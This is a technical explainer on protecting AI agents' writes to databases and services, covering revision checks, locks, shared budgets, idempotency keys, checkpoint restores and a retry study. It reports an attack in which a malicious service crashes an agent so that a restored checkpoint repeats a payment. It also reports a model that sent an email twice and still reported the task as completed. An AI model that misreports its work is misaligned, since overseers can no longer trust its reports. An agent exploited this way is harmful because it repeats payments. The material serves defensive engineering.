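The best argument for the revision check is that nobody has to list the possible dangers in advance, so it also stops unforeseen ones, provided they change the row. For example, a colleague might grant a credit on order 4412 after the agent reads the row, then reverse it in favour of a refund. A check for `credit = 0` would let the agent's credit through because the credit is zero again. A revision check would stop it because both changes raised the revision number.

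Zheng and colleagues also tested the check with conditions removed. Without the policy condition, it let through every write whose permission had been withdrawn. Without the condition on the item's status, it let through 81% of the writes based on an outdated status. Removing the test for repeated effects let through only a quarter of the repeats, because another condition caught them for twelve of the sixteen operations. Removing the integrity test alone let no invalid writes through, but removing it together with the test for repeats let through a quarter of the half-finished operations.

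Checking permissions against an outdated cache was as bad as not checking them, and checking the status of a neighbouring item by mistake was worse than either. None of these defects blocked a valid action, so a developer who looked only at refusals would not have noticed them.

Which check to use therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For an $80 credit on an order that staff annotate all day, a condition check avoids many needless refusals, and a forgotten condition costs $80. For deleting a customer's account, the revision check's extra refusals are worth accepting for the added protection. A tool can also apply both checks, using a revision that covers only the part of the record that matters.

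### Deleting a file that is still in use

Two of the five hazards also escaped the revision check, because the change was in another table. One of these was a file that an agent had judged to be unused and wanted to delete while a job was starting to use it. The obvious repair is to add the missing condition as a subquery, a query inside the statement that looks into the other table:

```sql
UPDATE files
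SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 88
  AND deleted = false
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM file_uses WHERE file_id = 88);
```

This works if the job has finished recording its use of the file before the deletion starts. It fails if the two overlap:

1. The job locks the row of file 88 and adds an entry to `file_uses`. It has not committed yet, so no other program can see the entry.
2. The deletion starts. The subquery finds no use of the file, and the statement waits for the lock on the row.
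3. The job commits its entry and releases the lock.
4. The deletion marks the file as deleted, although a job now needs it.

The failure comes from PostgreSQL's default mode, Read Committed, in which a statement works from the data that other programs had committed when it began. If a row changes while the statement is waiting for it, the database retests the condition on that row, as the manual passage quoted in pgsql-docs' *Unclear\mistakable description of UPDATE behaviour* (2021) explains. But the retest does not refresh the statement's view of other tables, so the subquery still misses the job's entry.

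The repair is to take the lock first and run the check as a new statement:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT id FROM files WHERE id = 88 FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE files
SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 88
  AND deleted = false
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM file_uses WHERE file_id = 88);
COMMIT;
```

The `SELECT … FOR UPDATE` line waits until the job has released the row. The `UPDATE` begins only after that, so it sees the job's entry and changes nothing. The job has to take the same lock and check that nobody has deleted the file before adding its entry.

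Zheng and colleagues ran each version 100 times per situation. When the job overlapped with the deletion, the version with only the subquery deleted the file in all 100 runs, while the version that also used the lock never deleted it. The lock raised the median time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. The experiment covers one condition and one kind of lock, but the mechanism is standard database behaviour, so the result should hold for similar conditions.

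### Write skew

The file was at risk because one program's check depended on data that another was changing. Two agents' checks can each depend on data the other is changing, as when two agents each credited a different order of the same customer. Database researchers call this write skew. Two transactions each read something that the other changes, but neither blocks the other because they write to different rows. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes the same problem in a code repository, where one agent sees no references to a definition and removes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it.

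A subquery that looks for credits on the customer's other orders would not help if both agents write at once, since neither statement can see the other's uncommitted credit. There are three common remedies:

- **A shared lock.** Both tools lock the customer's row before they look for credits. A script that does not take the lock can still cause a double credit.
- **Serializable transactions.** The database notices that each transaction has read what the other changed, and cancels one of them. In PostgreSQL the other writers must use this mode too.
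- **A constraint in the database.** The shop keeps credits in their own table and declares that each customer may appear there only once. The database then refuses a second credit from any writer.

A database constraint is the most dependable check, because nobody can forget to apply it, but most databases support only simple constraints. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) lists the main kinds available as keys, conditions within one row, and references from one table to another. A limit such as "at most five students per adviser" needs custom code.

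Agents that write their own SQL are unlikely to supply this code correctly. Kalumin and Deshpande gave two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, a database schema and six updates to write, each subject to a rule that the schema did not enforce. They asked each model for each update five times. When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 answers contained a check. When the prompt included all the rules, 40 answers added a condition such as `NOT EXISTS`, 15 ran a check first and raised an error if it failed, four had no check and one was empty. Only one of these 60 answers used a serializable transaction with retries.

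Some answers used locks, but inconsistently. One locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row. Another locked the adviser's row before counting students, but a different answer to the same request updated the table without a lock, which defeats the first answer's protection. Kalumin and Deshpande classified the SQL by reading it and did not run the answers against each other, so they did not measure how often damage actually occurs. The inconsistency is still a good reason to put conditions into a reviewed tool or the database instead of asking the model to write them each time.

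They propose a constraint index, an extra database structure that stores only what is needed to quickly check a rule spanning several tables. A PostgreSQL prototype handled up to 2.41 times as much work as the better of the existing correct methods.

### Facts kept in other systems

None of these remedies works for facts held in another company's service, or even another department's. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for business agents, distinguishes three levels of protection. At the strongest level, the target system tests the condition and makes the change in one step. At the second, the runtime tests the condition again just before it sends the request, which leaves time for the condition to change before the write. At the weakest, the runtime can only check the effect afterwards.

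ShiftGuard includes an example of the middle level. The tool checks with a separate permission service whether the agent may act, then makes a conditional write to the database that doesn't recheck the permission. In the forced races, every write whose permission was withdrawn between the two steps still went through. These writes made up 9.1% of all requests. In the timed test, the share was never above 0.5%.

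An approval can also expire without anyone changing a record, which leaves the revision unchanged, so a revision check won't catch it. ShiftGuard's check caught an expired approval because a program simulated the expiry by editing the row. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that an action needs authority when it takes effect, and that authority from earlier in the run is not enough. If the expiry time is in the database, the write can include it as a condition, such as `approval_expires > clock_timestamp()`. PostgreSQL's more familiar `now()` would be wrong in a long transaction, because it returns the transaction's start time.

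### Rechecking only what a change affects

A long task may depend on dozens of facts from several systems, and an agent does not always need to give up after a refusal. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, propose a runtime called ATR for this situation. When a revision has changed, ATR rechecks the decision and cancels the action only if the change matters.

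Their example is an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100 and then waits for approval. ATR stores what the agent read, the decision it reached and the conditions that justify the refund: the order arrived, it was defective, nobody has refunded it, £80 is within the limit, and the agent has the authority to refund. Each condition is a small program that ATR can run again. An index links every stored fact to the conditions that use it. Before the refund goes out, ATR does the following:

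1. It reads the current facts and compares their revisions with the stored ones.
2. It looks up the conditions that depend on the changed facts and runs only those.
3. It picks the most severe result. A new limit of £90 leaves the refund in place. A changed customer name only needs refreshing. If the item turns out not to be defective, the agent has to plan again. A limit of £50, or a refund by someone else, blocks the action.
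4. It passes the revisions it has just checked to the target system, which applies the refund only if they still match.

The last step closes the gap between the check and the write, but only for data that the target system can read. In one test, the refund policy was in a separate record and changed after ATR had checked it. When the target compared only the order's revision, it accepted all 100 invalid refunds. When it also compared the policy's revision, it rejected all 100. The 100 refunds were repetitions of one scripted sequence, so they confirm how the mechanism works but don't measure how often the problem arises.

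The main experiment repeated 15 cases, five changes in each of three scenarios, for a total of 210,000 runs. Without a check, all 126,000 invalid actions went ahead. A plain revision check stopped them but also made the agent replan in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. ATR gave the intended result every time. The experiment used no language model, and the developers who wrote the conditions also defined the right answers, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program works as they intended.

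ATR was also faster than running every condition. In a test with saved and resumed tasks, it ran 0.6 conditions per change instead of 6. With 4,093 stored reads, it took 9.3 microseconds, compared with 2,596 for a full scan. But the full scan is already so fast that running fewer conditions would save noticeable time only if each one required a slow request to another system, which the experiment did not measure.

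The harder problem is knowing which facts a decision depends on. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that revision checks make agents behave as if they had taken turns, provided that each proposal records everything it depended on and that each check and its write form one atomic step. The paper notes that a complete record is difficult for a language model to produce, since an order it places now may depend on a price quote from five turns earlier. ATR can link a decision to everything the model had in front of it, which is safe but causes more rechecks. That doesn't help if nobody wrote the condition. When the researchers deleted the one link that mattered in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, invalid actions got through at almost exactly those rates.

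### Shared budgets

Some conditions apply to a total that many actions contribute to. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both read the total as 9, conclude that their transfer is within the limit, and make it, bringing the total to 11. A revision check on the accounts doesn't detect the problem, because the agents wrote to different ones.

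*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) precisely defines a correct outcome. Let *S* be the amount spent before an action, *a* the action's amount and *L* the limit. The rule allows the action if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*, and the next action then starts from *S* + *a*. A refused action leaves *S* unchanged. The outcome is correct if the actions can be put in an order where applying the rule to each in turn gives exactly the system's decisions, and where any action that finished before another began comes before it. In the example, whichever transfer comes first raises *S* to 10, and the other is refused because 10 + 1 > 10, so no order allows both.

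Their system, MasuGate, enforces this with locks that cover only the data a rule needs. The rule is a short text separate from the program that makes transfers. The code that manages the budget declares a name, such as `team-budget:research`, for the total that the rule reads and the transfer changes. MasuGate locks that name, evaluates the rule, applies the transfer and releases the lock. Other teams' transfers use other names, so they can run in parallel. The guarantee fails if the declaration leaves out something the rule depends on, or if a script changes the budget without going through MasuGate.

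In a test on PostgreSQL, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A simple check followed by a write allowed 79 on average. When the program instead passed the current total to Cedar, a separate program for evaluating access rules, and acted on its answer, 81 went through. MasuGate allowed exactly 50, as did a single lock on everything. The single lock was slightly faster when a transfer took no time, but with 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, MasuGate completed 86 a second and the single lock 53.

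Waiting for a person's approval makes the problem worse, since others may spend the budget during the wait. MasuGate can check the rule again after the approval, which prevents overspending but may leave the approval unusable. It can also reserve the amount when it sends the request, so that nobody else can spend it. In a test where other transfers competed for the same budgets during a one-second wait, rechecking lost every pending approval and reservations lost none. However, reservations slowed other work. With 64 teams, 12% of unrelated transfers finished during the wait, compared with 18% under rechecking.

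Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases that drew on shared budgets and stock, using scripts in place of language models. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 72 on average, of which 59 were valid. MasuGate completed 71, all valid. The toolkit's built-in cost counter, which checks and charges in one step, never overspent. The invalid purchases came from team budgets and stock levels that the toolkit checked before a separate database write. This result depends on how Peng and Wu connected the toolkit to the database, so it is better evidence against separating the check from the write than against the toolkit itself.

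MasuGate cannot include an outside payment service in its locks, so Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget first, sending the payment with an idempotency key, and then spending or releasing the reservation once the outcome is known. They have not built or tested this.

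## Idempotency keys and how they stop duplicate writes

Unlike a revision check, an idempotency key can stop a duplicate email or card payment, because the receiving service keeps a record of the requests it has already carried out.

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. In HTTP, replacing or deleting an item counts as idempotent, but the POST and PATCH methods, which programs use to add things and make partial changes, do not. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard header that lets a client repeat such requests safely. For order 4412 the request might look like this:

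```http
POST /orders/4412/credits HTTP/1.1
Idempotency-Key: "8d1f0c52-6b7e-4a55-9c1e-2f3a90b7d411"
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount": 80, "reason": "Parcel arrived late"}
```

### Case C with a key

In case C the credit succeeds but the reply gets lost. With a key, it goes like this:

1. The runtime creates a random key and saves it to disk before sending anything.
2. It sends the request with the key.
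3. The service stores the key, a fingerprint of the request and the result, and adds the $80, all in one transaction.
4. The reply gets lost, and the runtime reports a timeout.
5. The runtime sends the same request again with the same key.
6. The service finds the key, adds nothing, and returns the stored result, "Credit granted".

The fingerprint is a short summary of the request's content, such as a checksum. In case D, the repeat arrives before the original request and triggers the credit. When the original arrives at 90 seconds, its key is already in the table.

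The service's transaction could be written in SQL as follows:

```sql
BEGIN;

INSERT INTO requests (key, fingerprint, result)
VALUES ('8d1f0c52-6b7e-4a55-9c1e-2f3a90b7d411',
        'credit:4412:80', 'Credit granted')
ON CONFLICT (key) DO NOTHING;

-- Continue only if the INSERT added a row.
UPDATE orders
SET credit = credit + 80,
    revision = revision + 1
WHERE id = 4412;

COMMIT;
```

The `requests` table allows each key only once. If the `INSERT` adds no row, the service skips the `UPDATE`, reads the stored row and returns its result.

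The service has to save the key and add the credit in the same transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. Otherwise, if it saved the key first and crashed before adding the credit, the repeated request would return success and the customer would get nothing. If it added the credit first and crashed before saving the key, the repeated request would add another $80.

*AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for agent developers, describes a looser procedure. The program looks for an existing result, runs the operation if there is none, and then records the result. A conditional write stops two parallel retries from both creating a record. This procedure is convenient when the records are in a separate store, but if the program crashes after running the operation and before recording the result, a retry will still duplicate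 the operation.

### Changed content, overlapping requests and stored errors

Suppose the agent reconsiders after the timeout and sends the same key with $60 instead of $80. Without a fingerprint, the service would return the stored success, and the agent would tell the customer about a $60 credit when the order has $80. Comparing fingerprints lets the service detect the changed amount and reject the request. The payment company Stripe describes such a comparison in its documentation, *Idempotent requests*. Jena and colleagues recommend status code 422 for the rejection and let the service decide whether the fingerprint covers the whole request or only selected fields.

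After such a refusal, a new key is safe only if the original request has permanently failed. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to first confirm that the original didn't succeed and isn't still running. A model that controls its own keys could easily skip this check and treat the refusal as a formatting problem to fix with a new key.

A repeat can also arrive while the service is still working on the original. In the SQL above, PostgreSQL makes the repeat's `INSERT` wait until the original transaction ends. Services that take longer usually reply 409 Conflict, and the client should wait and send the same key again. Kubernetes also uses 409 for an outdated revision, but in that case the client must read the data again. The runtime therefore has to check the error's description as well as its code. If a client treats a request that is still running as failed, it may clean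 up after a write that is about to succeed.

Services differ in what they store after an error. In version 1 of its API, Stripe stores the reply once execution has begun, even if the reply is a 500 (server error). Every repeat then gets the same 500, although the payment may have gone through. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and look up the payment. If Stripe rejects a request before execution, for example because a parameter is invalid, it stores nothing, so the client can correct the request and try again. In version 2, Stripe responds to a repeat by trying to finish the failed work, and sends the client an updated reply.

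### When stored keys expire

Most services eventually delete old keys, and after that a repeat counts as a new request.

| Service | How long it recognises a repeat |
|---|---|
| Chargebee (subscription billing) | 30 minutes |
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days |

These periods suit programs that retry within seconds, but an agent may take much longer. If it sends a payment on Friday at 5 p.m., gets a timeout, and waits until Monday at 9 a.m. for someone to look at it, 64 hours have passed and the old key may no longer prevent a second payment. An agent can also still be working when Chargebee's half hour ends, since Anthropic found that Claude Code sometimes works for more than 45 minutes at a stretch.

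After 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The client should find out what happened, and contact support if it can't. A runtime can enforce this by storing the time of the first attempt with the key and refusing to resend after the deadline.

A shop that runs its own credit service can keep the keys. At 500 bytes each, the records for a million credits take up half a gigabyte.

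### Effects in another company's system

The shop's database cannot include a card refund in its transaction, because the payment company carries out the refund. The shop can still make the refund repeatable if the payment company accepts keys too:

1. The shop's service commits a record with the agent's key and the status "started".
2. It requests the refund from the payment company, with a key derived from the agent's key.
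3. It commits the result to the record.

If the service crashes between steps 2 and 3, the next attempt finds the record at "started" and requests the refund again with the same derived key. The payment company recognises the key and returns the earlier result. AWS recommends passing keys on like this, both to outside systems and to other agents that take over part of a task. If any system or agent in the chain doesn't receive a key, duplicates become possible from that point on.

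Many email services don't accept keys. If the record shows only "started", the shop has to either resend the email and risk a duplicate, or not resend it and risk the customer getting none. Munjal, in conference slides on tools for agents, recommends an outbox, a table to which the service adds the email in the same transaction as the credit. A separate program then sends whatever is in the table. No email goes out for a credit that failed, but the sending program can still crash after sending an email but before marking it as sent, and then send it again. A second confirmation email does little harm. For a payment through an outside service that doesn't accept keys, it is safer to stop and have a person check.

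### The state of the Idempotency-Key draft

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted the proposal by Jena and colleagues as an Internet-Draft, but it is not yet a standard. The current version, 08, appeared on 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. The draft lists Stripe, Adyen, Worldpay and six others as users of the header. PayPal, Square and others use the same idea under different names, which is one reason for wanting a standard.

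The draft recommends that services requiring a key return a 400 error when a request lacks one. But a client cannot assume that an unfamiliar service supports keys. If the service ignores the header, it will carry out a retried request a second time. Developers can test this by sending the same request and key twice to a test account and counting the results.

The previous version, Jena and Dalal's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), recommended responding to a repeated request with the result of the completed operation, whether a success or an error. The latest version instead calls for a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent", and the working group is still discussing the new wording.

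This affects agents that also use revision checks. Suppose the credit moved order 4412 to revision 18, and a colleague has since moved it to 19. A stored reply contains 18, so the agent's next write fails and it has to reread the order. A newly composed reply might contain 19, and a runtime that records revisions from replies would then act as if the model had seen the colleague's change. The agent's next write would pass the revision check despite being based on outdated information. To be safe, the runtime should discard its recorded revision after a repeated request and make the agent reread the order. Stripe marks stored replies with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`.

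### Which key an agent should use

An ordinary program retries by sending the same request again. An agent's runtime can do this too, but if it reports the error to the model instead, the model writes a new call, and the details may change. The reason given may change from "Parcel arrived late" to "Late delivery", or the amount from $80 to $75. Whether the service recognises the new call as a repeat depends on how the runtime makes the idempotency key.

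Generating a random key for every attempt is the worst choice, because no two attempts will match. AWS warns against this and suggests hashing the workflow's ID, the type of task and the request's content. A hash is a short code computed from data, and the same data always gives the same code. AWS says the same operation will therefore always produce the same key. That is true of a program that rebuilds its request identically, but a model may reword a sentence when it retries, which changes the key.

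The runtime can leave out the free text and hash only the fields that define the action, such as the order number and the amount. Rewording then no longer changes the key, but separate actions are more likely to share one. If the customer is owed two separate $80 credits on the same order, both requests get the same key, and the service answers the second with the stored success of the first. The agent then reports two credits, although the customer received only one.

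Alternatively, the runtime can use the identifier that comes with each tool call as the key. Every call the model writes has a different identifier, so two intended credits stay separate, but the key will not stop a duplicate if the model writes the same call again.

The key can also be tied to a step in the task's plan. For example, when the agent first proposes compensating the customer for order 4412, the runtime records that step and creates a key for it. Every call for the step carries the same key, however the model words the call. If a later call changes the amount, the service rejects it because the key was already used with different content.

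The table shows how many credits the customer ends up with if the original request succeeds but its reply is lost, except in the last row, where no reply is lost. The keys made from arguments also include the task number, so they never match another task's keys.

| What happens | Right number | Key from all arguments | Key from order and amount | Key from tool-call identifier | Key from planned step |
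|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The runtime resends the call unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model rewords the reason | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The model changes $80 to $75 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The model replans and creates a new step | 1 | 1 if the wording is identical, otherwise 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The task requires two $80 credits | 2 | 1 if the wording is identical, otherwise 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 if the plan lists both |

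Basing the key on the planned step works best, but the runtime must know which step each call belongs to. If the model has to identify the step, it can get it wrong. A workable rule is to use the same key for every `grant_credit` call for order 4412 within the task while the outcome of a credit on that order is unknown. Once the runtime knows that the credit succeeded, a further credit needs a new step in the plan. This rule also covers the row where the model replans, provided the runtime keeps unresolved steps when the plan changes.

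Even a good key identifies only one agent's intended write. If a second agent handles a complaint from the same customer, its task and key are different, and only a condition such as `credit = 0` or a database constraint stops it from issuing a second credit.

Keys derived from business data are also easy to guess, and Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses another client's key could retrieve the stored reply. The service should therefore look up each key together with the identity of the client that sent it. Stripe advises against putting personal data such as email addresses in keys.

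### Mandatory keys in the Agent-First Tool API

Tools can deduplicate writes only if their developers remember to build that in. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) makes the framework responsible instead. It describes a commercial system for managing work orders in which agents have 85 tools. Of these, 45 are read-only, and each of the 40 that make changes must have an idempotency key.

Every tool's description contains a list called `idempotency_key_fields`, which names the inputs that go into the key. If the same key recurs within a set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns the stored result. Pan and Hou give three reasons why a model might repeat a call: a timeout, an unclear result, or an earlier result that has dropped out of its context. In all three cases, a key built from the chosen fields still matches when the model writes a new call, which would change a key built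 from the tool-call identifier.

The system also lets agents describe things in words, such as "downtown branch" instead of a store number. A key made from that description would change if the model wrote "the branch downtown" on its next attempt. Looking up the store first and making the key from its number is safer. If two coffee machines break at the same branch on one day, the second ticket may get the same key as the first, so the fields used to make the key also need to identify the machine.

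Pan and Hou claim that mandatory keys eliminate a class of data corruption by agents, but they did not measure duplicates. On 50 tasks, the success rate was 64% with conventional interfaces and 88% with their full design. Most of that improvement probably comes from name lookup, since errors with invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2.

### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a crash or a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but not the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this mismatch defeats idempotency keys.

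In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply and crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob ends up with $1,000. He can repeat the attack, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

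One test ran Claude Code on a small open model, Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restored checkpoint did.

The result comes from only ten runs with one model, but it hardly depends on the model. The agent created the key after the checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint erased it. Any program that then generated a new random key would also pay twice. Language models add a further problem for keys derived from a request's arguments. Even at the setting meant to make their output repeatable, small rounding differences can change the text, so the restored agent may word the same request differently and so produce a different key.

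Zheng, Yang and colleagues also reviewed bug reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and found problems with repeated tool calls in all of them. LangGraph reran tools on resuming, CrewAI resent emails, and retries in n8n caused repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The bug reports show that these problems occur outside the laboratory, but not how often.

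The simplest remedy is to keep the runtime's keys in a journal that is not reset when a checkpoint is restored. When the restored agent reaches the same step, the runtime attaches the same key, and the bank returns the result of the original transfer. The runtime must be able to recognise the step, so the step's identifier should be saved in the checkpoint or derived from the task.

Sometimes an operator restores a checkpoint because the agent should do something different. *ACRFence* proposes a proxy between the agent and its tools to distinguish repeated calls from new ones. The proxy logs every irreversible call, and after a restore a small language model compares each new call with the log. If only incidental details such as the reference number differ, the proxy returns the logged result. If the recipient or the amount differs, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new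 branch. The researchers have not built the proxy, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker. A fingerprint of the recipient and the amount would make the same distinction without a model, but somebody would have to choose the fields for every tool.

Permissions can be reused in the same way. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and has it delete another customer's data. An idempotency key would not stop the second deletion, because it is a new action. In the experiment, both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the token was genuine. When the service kept its own record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

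### Why the key lookup comes before the revision check

Keys and revision checks protect against different errors, as the four cases show. Here every request in the "Revision check" column carries revision 17.

| Case | Revision check alone | Key alone |
|---|---|---|
| A: a colleague adds a note | Refuses the credit (a false block) | Grants the credit |
| B: a colleague grants the $80 | Refuses the credit | Grants a second credit |
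| C: the reply gets lost and the agent retries | Reports a conflict | Returns the stored success |
| D: the original arrives after the retry | Refuses the original | Returns the stored success |

An idempotency key fails in case B because it contains no information about the order. The agent has never used this key before, so the service processes the request.

In case C the revision check prevents the double credit, but the conflict it reports comes from the agent's own write. An agent that doesn't realize this may still make a duplicate write. Suppose order 4412 already had a $20 credit, and the agent's task is to add $80. The write succeeds, bringing the credit to $100 and the order to revision 18, but the reply is lost. The retry with revision 17 fails, so the agent rereads the order and finds a credit of $100, with no sign of who changed it. It may conclude that a colleague raised the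 credit and add its own $80 with revision 18, bringing the total to $180.

A service that supports both controls avoids this only if it looks up the key first. If it compared revisions first, the retry would fail at that point, and the service would never reach the stored success. The correct order is:

1. Look up the key. If it exists and the fingerprint matches, return the stored result and ignore the revision.
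2. If the key is new, compare the revision.
3. If the revision matches, make the change and store the key in the same transaction. If it doesn't, report a conflict and store nothing.

The HTTP standard edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke allows a server to report success for a request with an outdated tag if the requested change already appears to have taken effect.

If the service stores nothing after a conflict, the agent in case A can reread the order, decide that the credit is still right, and resend the request with revision 18 and the same key. If an earlier attempt arrives after that, the service will find the key already stored and won't apply the credit again. The fingerprint must leave out the revision. Otherwise, the service would reject the corrected request if an earlier attempt had already succeeded.

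A stored success result shows only that the credit went through at the time. A colleague may have reversed it since, so an agent should read the order again before telling the customer about the balance.

### What idempotentHint promises

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling tools. An MCP tool's description can include a field called `idempotentHint`, which is false by default. According to the MCP documentation, a value of true indicates that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect on the tool's environment. A client could treat such a tool as "safe to retry on failure", according to a March 2026 post on the MCP blog.

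The hint is a statement by the server, and nothing enforces it. The post stresses that clients must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server, and that many servers leave such fields out. Even an honest hint promises less than it seems to:

- **It covers only identical arguments.** A model that rewrites the call after an error may change them.
- **It doesn't consider other writers.** Munjal recommends tools that set a value, such as `set_quantity(7)`, over tools that increase one, because setting a value twice does no harm. But if a colleague changes the quantity to 5 between the two calls, the retry changes it back to 7. The hint is correct, and the colleague's change is still lost.
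- **It carries no key.** A tool that adds $80 can honestly claim the hint only if it recognises repeats in some way of its own.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints and no idempotency key in the protocol's latest version, from 28 July 2026. In March, a developer had proposed a key field in MarlzRana (2026), *wip*, so that a client could retry with the same key after a timeout. A maintainer of the protocol's Python software closed the request because the software cannot add a field that the specification lacks. Plans to add keys to the specification had gone to a working group, which had not yet filed a proposal.

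The new version also makes retries more common. Under the previous version, a client could reconnect after an interruption and receive the reply it had missed. Now the reply is lost, and the client has to resend the call as a new request with a new request ID, so the ID cannot serve as an idempotency key. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says that a server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but the server may already have applied the credit to the order by then.

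Retries can occur even when nothing has failed. If a tool needs confirmation halfway through, the server returns a question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A tool that changed something before asking will change it again unless it detects that the call is a repeat. The server can include its own identifier in the data it sends with the question to make this possible, but the tool's developer has to think of doing so.

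Until the protocol has a key field, a tool can accept the key as an ordinary argument. The runtime should fill in the key and hide the argument from the model, which would otherwise have to generate a key and repeat it exactly after every error.

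## Retrying after a timeout: what experiments found

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. When a write to such a service times out, the agent has to decide whether to send it again. Li measured how well agents make that decision, using a test environment called LIMBO.

LIMBO simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Of the eleven kinds of write that would create a duplicate if an agent repeated them, only charging a customer and posting to one of the four social platforms accept an idempotency key. The services also differ in what an agent sees when it checks whether a write succeeded. The billing service lists a new charge immediately, the email service's Sent folder can be two minutes out of date, and one social platform has no list of posts.

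In a typical task, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and then emails the finance department. The longest task has about ten writes. Apart from some fault-free runs for comparison, LIMBO interferes with one chosen write in each run, using one of twelve faults:

| What the agent sees | What happens | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The service never executes the write | Read back, then resend |
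| Timeout | The service executes the write, but the reply gets lost (case C) | Read back, then stop |
| Timeout | The write takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it (case D) | Resend with the original key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | The write takes effect between 40 seconds and 2 hours later | Resend with the original key |
| Error 500 | The service never executes the write | Read back, then resend |
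| Error 500 | The service executes the write | Read back, then stop |
| Timeout on a batch | The service executes the first half | Read back, then send only the missing rows |
| Success | The network delivers the request twice, and the service executes both copies | Send a key with the first request |
| One of four clear errors, such as "too many requests" | The service never executes the write | Act on the error message |

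After each run, a program checks a ledger of everything the services did against what the task required. A run counts as an exactly-once success only if every required effect happened, none happened twice, and the agent damaged no unrelated record. If the agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, that still counts as a duplicate.

Li tested nine models from five companies in a minimal runtime, and some of them also in three production runtimes (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The study had 25,930 runs in total.

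### Lost replies, late commits and double deliveries

Reading back the data settles case C, and the six strongest models, which Li calls frontier models, nearly always did this. They duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. The averages exclude the ninth model, GPT-4.1, because it hit a usage limit and completed only 87% of its planned runs.

A 500 error misled agents more often than a timeout did, because it is easy to mistake for a sign that the write failed. When the service had executed the write despite the error, the frontier models duplicated it in 8% of runs and the two weaker models in 47%. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a 500, immediately sent the email again and reported the task as completed, although both emails had gone out.

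In case D, where a read-back comes too early to show the credit, the frontier models duplicated the write in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again, but the original post went up as well.

Some agents waited before resending, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute and then resent the write produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose lists were slow to update, and they waited out the stated lag, counting from the error. For example, an agent sends an email at 0 seconds, gets a timeout at 30 seconds, and waits two minutes for the Sent folder to update. The email went out at 90 seconds and won't appear in the folder until 210 seconds, so the agent doesn't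 find it at 150 seconds and sends another.

When agents never sent the late write again, it took effect exactly once in 83 of 84 runs. But the agents could not know that the request was only late. If the service had never executed it, not resending it would have left the task unfinished.

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check for a duplicate. With frontier models, 74% of these runs produced a duplicate write, and the rate was almost the same for each model. Whether a duplicate occurs depends on the service, because only an idempotency key sent with the first request or a write that is harmless to repeat prevents it.

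Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. For faults that a read-back can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the service's interface for 30%. For late commits and double deliveries, the model accounted for 8% and the interface for 81%. The choice of runtime made almost no difference. The three production runtimes had duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for the minimal one.

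### Why checking alone cannot work

Li proves that no strategy that relies only on reading back can both always complete the task and handle late commits correctly. A better model therefore could not solve case D by checking more carefully.

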